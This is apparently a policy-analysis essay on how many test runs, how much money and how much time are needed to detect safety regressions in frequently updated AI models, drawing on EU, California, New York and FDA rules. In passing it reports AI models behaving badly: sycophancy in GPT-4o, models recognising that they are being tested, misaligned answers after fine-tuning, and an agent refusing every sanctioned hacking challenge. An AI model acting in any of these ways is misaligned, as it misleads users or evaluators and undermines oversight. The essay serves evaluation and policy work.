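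To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of dangerous capability, apart from a negligible margin of error. There must also be no materially different risk scenarios and no known differences between the models likely to increase the risk. These conditions are sensible, but the first depends on what "negligible" means. If 12% of answers flip between two models, a benchmark with 200 questions has a margin of error of almost 5 points. A company that treated any difference within that margin as negligible would find it easier to qualify with a smaller benchmark. If negligible means 1 point, a benchmark needs about 7,400 questions to show that two equally capable models are that close.

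The Code comes closest to setting a statistical standard. It requires full evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and lists large enough samples and the measurement of statistical power as part of that rigour, but it sets no sample size, power level or margin. The lighter tests between full assessments, which most small updates would get, do not have to be as rigorous.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Almost no ordinary fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. The fine-tuning on insecure code that raised misaligned answers nearly tenfold in Dickson's study would have been far below it. When the original developer trains its own model further, the guidelines treat the result as part of the same model's life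 cycle, so the developer's existing duties continue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a model is "substantially modified", since the law gives no numerical test. Anthropic explains how it complies with SB 53 and the EU Code in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

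New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. Those records would have had to include the number of items and runs. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, including the duty to report on new and substantially modified models. Neither law sets a sample size or a level of power.

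The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check against. They could still ask from the start how small a change each safety test can detect.

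### Approving future changes in advance

US medical device regulators have dealt with a similar problem. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Repeated reviews are impractical for software that learns from new data every few months. In 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

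In its guidance for AI software, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes, specific enough for reviewers to assess;
2. a protocol for making and testing each change, including the data, the statistical analysis and the results that count as a pass;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

If a version fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The manufacturer proposes a test for its own device, and FDA reviewers decide whether it is good enough before anyone has seen the results. The FDA does not set one sample size for all devices. Under a similar provision in EU law, changes that the provider of a high-risk AI system planned at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provision does not cover general-purpose models.

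The developer in the running example could write such a plan for compression, changes to the system prompt and light fine-tuning. The plan would specify the 20 metrics, a margin of half a point for each and the number of items. To keep small increases from adding up over several updates, it would also need to limit the total rise since the last full assessment, perhaps to one point. New tools or a new generation of the model would fall outside the plan and require a full assessment.

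The comparison with medicine has limits. Unlike a chatbot, which has millions of uses, a device that looks for tumours in scans has one purpose, and doctors can eventually find out whether it was right. A plan written for a chatbot in early 2025 might well have left out sycophancy. No American agency has the power to approve such a plan, as the FDA does for medical devices, so for now a developer would have to publish its own and let outsiders or auditors check whether it followed the plan.

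### Should the rules set numbers?

Numerical requirements would limit developers' freedom to choose how precise their tests are and how to describe the results. A required level of power would prevent a company from calling two versions "comparable" based on a test that was unlikely to detect a difference. It would also make companies' claims easier to compare and give auditors a specific standard to check.

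A single number for every test would be hard to choose, though. Suppose the law required every test to have 80% power to detect a doubling of the harmful-response rate. At a rate of 1%, that takes about 1,800 runs per version. At 0.01%, it takes about 185,000, which is too many for long agent tasks. A fixed margin of half a percentage point would be too lenient at low rates, because it would let a rate of 0.01% rise fiftyfold.

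A developer could also easily meet a required number of runs without learning much. It could reword the same 50 requests or run the same 25 scenarios 40 times each. It might replace expert exercises, which can involve only a few dozen people, with automated tests that easily produce large samples. A large sample also doesn't correct for a poor grader or a model that recognises the test. Mowshowitz argues that because tests become more misleading over time, similar scores for a newer model suggest that developers are losing ground.

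These are good arguments against requiring one sample size for every test, but not against requiring developers to report numbers. A rule could require developers to publish, for each comparison they use to justify a release, the number of independent items, the runs per item, a confidence interval for the change and the smallest change the test could detect. Developers already have this information or can calculate it in minutes. For the most serious harms, the rule could also require them to set a margin before testing and explain it. A regulator or auditor could then challenge a margin that was too wide, as FDA reviewers can.

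Disclosure would let customers, journalists and auditors know how large an increase in harm a test could miss, which they often cannot work out from the cards now. It would also give regulators evidence about what precision is achievable for each kind of test before they set any requirements. Disclosure alone might not change much, though, because a company could report that its test would miss a tripling of some harm and release the model anyway.

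## What the runs cost in money and time at current release rates

The running example uses a rate of 26 updates a year, or one every two weeks. Based on release notes from OpenAI and Anthropic, this rate seems realistic for a large developer across all its models, although any single model changes less often.

### How often developers ship

OpenAI made at least 13 changes to its models between 10 January and 9 July 2026, an average of one every 15 days. That count combines its *Model Release Notes* (2026) and *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Six of the changes were new models, from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.6 Sol. Three were revisions of an "Instant" model that kept its name, one was a new system prompt, and three changed a model's thinking time. Ten of the 13 came before 19 March. The true number is probably higher, because the model notes list a revision of GPT-5.5 Instant in May but not its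 launch. The pace continued in the autumn, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as arriving in OpenAI's API on 18 November.

Anthropic had five launches between 1 September and 9 November, an average of 17 days apart, counting each Fable model and its Mythos twin as one. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) gives the date for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) gives those for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Only the Fable line had two launches, ten weeks apart. A developer may therefore have ten weeks to prepare a comparison of two Fable models, but its testers have a new model to evaluate every two or three weeks.

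Google also changes its model names often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was on a public cost leaderboard in June, and by December Gray Swan was testing Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon. The names don't show how many updates Google released in between, so they can't be used to compare its release rate with those of the other two companies.

Developers sometimes update a model by accident. When OpenAI shortened two of GPT-5.2's thinking-time settings on 10 January, it unintentionally shortened a third, called Extended, and did not restore it until 4 February. Less reasoning can change how safely a model behaves, as Kaplan's fine-tuning experiment showed. A developer that tests only planned updates would have missed this one. A small test of the live service on a fixed schedule might have detected any effect on safety.

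Developers' staff also use checkpoints that the public sees much later or never. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a chart by the evaluation group METR that dates Anthropic's internal snapshots by when most employees could use them. On that chart, the snapshots were about 5 points ahead of the public models on a capability index from late February to late September. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* says Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public for over four months. A developer that fully tested four internal checkpoints for every public release would need four times as many runs.

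### What one run costs

Running and grading one chat prompt costs roughly five cents at list prices. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, and twice as much for Fable 5.2. With 500 tokens in and 1,000 out, including reasoning, one answer costs 2.2 cents from Opus 5.5 or 4.4 cents from Fable 5.2. Having Opus 5.5 grade the answer adds 1.4 cents if it reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300. A developer running its own model probably pays less.

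Agent runs cost far more, because the agent calls the model at every step. Shi and colleagues quote figures from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that records what it costs to run models through one coding agent. In June 2026, a pass through the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935, or $1.43 to $1.87 per problem. Across five benchmarks and three models, the cost ranged from $0.74 to about $12.50 per task. The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of benchmark. On GAIA, a test of general tool use, a full pass cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with a Claude 5 model.

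The Holistic Agent Leaderboard gives similar figures. In the data that Srinivasan and Menzies analysed, the most accurate agent cost $170.78 to run on 48 software problems, or $3.56 per problem, and a competitor cost $34.16, or $0.71 per problem. The cheaper agent scored 14.6 points lower, but 48 problems were too few to show that it was really worse.

Published costs can be badly wrong. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the cost of one run from its token records and got $41.76, while the leaderboard listed $489.29. The difference came from how the leaderboard accounted for text that the provider had cached. They also found that estimating the cost of the full benchmark from medium-difficulty problems alone gave a figure 20% too low. A developer should therefore price a random sample of its own tasks before setting a budget.

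Security tasks are somewhat cheaper. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran 39 hacking challenges three times each, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt for most models. The average attempt cost $0.36 with GPT-5.5 and $0.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, excluding servers and analysts' time. All 117 attempts with Claude Fable 5 cost $1.64 in total, but it refused every one, so a very low cost may mean that the agent never tried the tasks.

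Capping the cost of each attempt saves money but, like a token limit, can lower the score. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% of the challenges with a cap of 80 cents and 86% with a cap of $2.10.

Long autonomous tasks have no standard price. If Fable 5.2 reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million during a task, the list price is $120, though caching can lower it considerably. Human time has no standard price either, so the estimates here assume $150 an hour, including overheads.

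Suppose a developer runs a controlled trial in which one group of people attempts a dangerous task with the old model and another group attempts it with the new one. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30% takes about 50 people per group. If each person works for 16 hours, the trial takes 1,600 hours and costs $240,000, excluding laboratory and recruitment costs.

| Kind of test | Approximate cost |
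|---|---|
| Chat prompt with automatic grading | $0.04 to $0.06 |
| Security challenge, main closed models | $0.35 to $0.81 |
| Coding or tool-use task | $0.71 to $12.50 |
| Long autonomous task | $120 |
| Hour of expert red-teaming | $150 (assumed) |
| Trial with 100 participants | $240,000 (at the assumed hourly rate) |

### The annual bill for the running example

After correcting for 20 metrics, the developer needs about 8,000 items per metric, or 160,000 runs per update and 4.2 million a year. To show that one severe behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs, the developer needs 300,000 runs per update without an occurrence, or 7.8 million a year. The table shows the cost of both at 5 cents per chat prompt and $1.50 per agent run.

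| Goal | Runs a year | Chat prompts | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% on 20 metrics | 4.2 million | $208,000 | $6.2 million |
| Show that one behaviour is rarer than 1 in 100,000 | 7.8 million | $390,000 | $11.7 million |
| Both | 12 million | $598,000 | $17.9 million |

The first row counts only runs of the new version. Running the old version alongside it, to guard against changes in the test conditions, doubles the figures in that row. The agent figures also depend on the kind of task. At the prices above, 12 million runs would cost about $4 million for the cheapest security challenges, $150 million for the most expensive coding tasks and $1.4 billion for long autonomous tasks.

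For a large developer, the chat tests are a minor expense. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and a year of chat tests would cost less than 1% of that. The tests also use little computing capacity, since 12 million prompts equal about seven minutes of ChatGPT traffic at the 2.5 billion messages a day that Superlines reports. The agent tests would cost about 18% of Altman's figure, which would be a significant but affordable expense for a large company.

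Writing the items can cost more than running them. If a specialist needed five minutes for each of the 160,000 items, the work would take 13,300 hours and cost $2 million, nearly ten times the cost of a year of chat runs on those items. The developer would have to pay part of this again whenever a test set had to be replaced. A language model can write variations of existing items for almost nothing, but similar items provide less information. Developers that have real conversations can take items from them at much lower cost.

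Checking flagged responses is another large cost. Suppose the true harmful-response rate is 1% and the grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. It will flag about 150 of the 8,000 responses on each metric, or 3,000 per update. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about 150 hours per update and costs roughly $590,000 a year, almost three times as much as the runs. Reviewing long agent transcripts would take far more time.

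### What cannot run in parallel

A developer can avoid most of the wait for short runs by paying to run many copies of the model in parallel. With 1,000 copies and ten seconds per run, all 460,000 chat runs for one update finish in about 77 minutes. The same number of half-hour agent tasks would take 9.6 days with 1,000 copies, or about a day with 10,000.

Running more copies of a model in parallel doesn't shorten any single task. OpenAI describes models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or weeks, and an evaluation that includes a week-long task takes at least a week. Paying for faster output can help a little. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, but it doesn't speed up the programs the agent runs or the websites it waits for.

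Adapting the test software also takes time. Anthropic warns that code written for Haiku 4.5 can break on Haiku 5.5, which may reject requests that set the temperature. The newer model also splits the same text into more tokens, so a fixed token limit holds less text. A tester has to change the test to handle these differences, then decide whether the two models' results are still comparable.

Human work usually takes longer than the runs. Five reviewers would need about four working days for the 150 hours of checking, so with one day of runs the process would take five days if they found no problem. If they found one, the developer would have to fix it and test again, since a fix changes the model. Four days for the fix and five more for the second round of runs and review would bring the total to 14 working days, which is longer than a two-week release cycle.

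Recent practice is close to this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its API 12 days after SecureBio received the variant with corrected refusals.

Outside evaluators often get less time than that. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled access periods from published documents, using a language model for the research and spot-checking the results. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and spent three weeks on GPT-5. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to formally assess that model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken a long time. The list leaves out evaluations with no published duration, so it may not be typical.

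The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That is about four weeks, or two full cycles in the running example. A developer could not give every update that much time unless it tested several versions at once or released less often.

### Waiting periods

Several proposals from November and December 2026 would guarantee time for testing by making developers wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) with an auditor. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The rule would apply to model families that are substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. An auditor could allow early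 use in an emergency.

Training could continue during the wait. annawang argues that blocking training too would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. The wait might need to get longer because short tests are worse at revealing problems with memory, long tasks and large groups of agents.

Read strictly, the rule restarts the clock after every fix, because new weights have a new hash. This would protect against fixes that cause new problems, but it could make a developer reluctant to fix a minor fault on day nine. annawang mentions a variant in which the clock starts from a sufficiently similar checkpoint. The developer would then have to show that the two are similar, which requires a non-inferiority test with thousands of items if the margin is small.

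Anthropic's CEO proposes legislation to slow frontier development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which is narrower than annawang's rule because it restricts capabilities research and not every internal use. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), so its recent release rate may not continue.

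Fourteen days is long enough for the automated tests in the running example. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, 300,000 hour-long agent runs take 12.5 days, which leaves a day and a half to examine the results. Fourteen days is too short for METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5 or for the Code's 20 business days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a human trial, a fix and a second round of tests. Any of these waits helps only if the developer runs tests during it, so a rule that sets a waiting period would also have to require testing.

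The delay to research may be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They expect the delay to be small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that the same wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they do not confirm each other. Gould and Bostock consider the small delay a weakness because they want more time to reduce risk, but it is an advantage for someone who mainly wants time to test.

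In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring at least 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. That would produce far more data than any test before release. Even a service with 100,000 messages a day would collect 9 million in 90 days, several times the 1.85 million needed to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 harmful responses per 100,000. But the public would receive the harmful responses, so the plan is much better suited to detecting mild and reversible harms than help with weapons.

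### Three different budgets

A large developer can afford the chat runs and has the old model versions, the weights and a supply of real conversations, but it is short of reviewers and time.

Outside evaluators have limited access to models. In three days, with 50 agents running at once, an evaluator can complete 3,600 hour-long runs for about $5,400 at $1.50 each. If the runs were independent and none showed the behavior being tested for, they would rule out rates above about 1 in 1,200. This is useful evidence, but only if the evaluator has built the tests beforehand. The public version of a model may also be the wrong one to test. In Kassianik and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts at the hacking challenges, so its score of 9% mostly reflects its safeguards. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in companies with roughly the same access as employees, which should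 help with both problems. Anthropic has begun doing this.

A small company that builds on someone else's model has less money but a narrower product. It might track three metrics with 3,700 prompts each, which costs $555 per update and about $14,000 a year. If its product is an agent, the same plan costs $433,000 a year at $1.50 per run. Running only 620 tasks per metric would cut this to about $73,000, but the smallest rise the company could detect would then be from 1% to about 3%.

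The small company can also lose its baseline when the supplier retires the old model. Anthropic announced on 30 September that it would retire Sonnet 4.5 from its API on 30 November. After a retirement, nobody outside the supplier can run the two versions side by side, so customers have those two months to run the comparison and save the old model's full responses.

### A tiered schedule

A developer can spend less by running a cheap test on every update and saving the expensive tests for larger changes. The plan below assumes that 15 of the 20 metrics use chat prompts and five use agent tasks. Its costs are for runs of the new version, at the same rates as before.

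| When | Tests | Cost each time | Times a year | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 3,700 prompts per chat metric, 620 tasks per agent metric | $7,400 | 26 | $193,000 |
| New model, or two months since the last full test | 8,000 items on all 20 metrics, 300,000 chat runs for one severe behaviour | $81,000 | 6 | $486,000 |
| New generation | 500 long tasks, 500 hours of red-teaming, a trial with 100 people | $375,000 | 2 | $750,000 |

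The tiered plan costs about $1.4 million a year. Running the two more expensive sets of tests at every update would cost $11.9 million. Testing the old version alongside the new one adds about $600,000 to the tiered plan. Each full test should compare the new version with the one that passed the previous full test, so that small losses over several updates show up together. Reviewing flagged responses and writing new items cost extra.

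The cheap tests would miss many moderate increases in harmful actions by agents. A test with 620 tasks has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a rise in the rate of harmful actions from 1% to 1.5%. If the product handles 10,000 relevant agent tasks a day, such a rise could mean 3,000 additional harmful actions in the two months before the next full test.

They would also miss some large changes in rare behaviour. Running 3,700 relevant prompts would almost certainly produce at least one case if an update raised the rate of a severe behaviour to 1 in 1,000, but would have only a 31% chance of doing so if the rate rose to 1 in 10,000. A single case of a severe behaviour should therefore trigger a full test, even though one case is far from statistically significant.

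The schedule depends on the developer knowing which changes are small. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The company had intended only to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. A developer can reduce the risk of misjudging an update by running the full tests whenever the update changes far more individual results than a rerun of the unchanged model does, even if the average score has hardly moved.

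None of these tests would reveal a fault that no metric covers, like GPT-4o's sycophancy. Having people read 300 pairs of old and new responses at every update would help. At two minutes per pair, this takes ten hours and costs $1,500 per update, or $39,000 a year.
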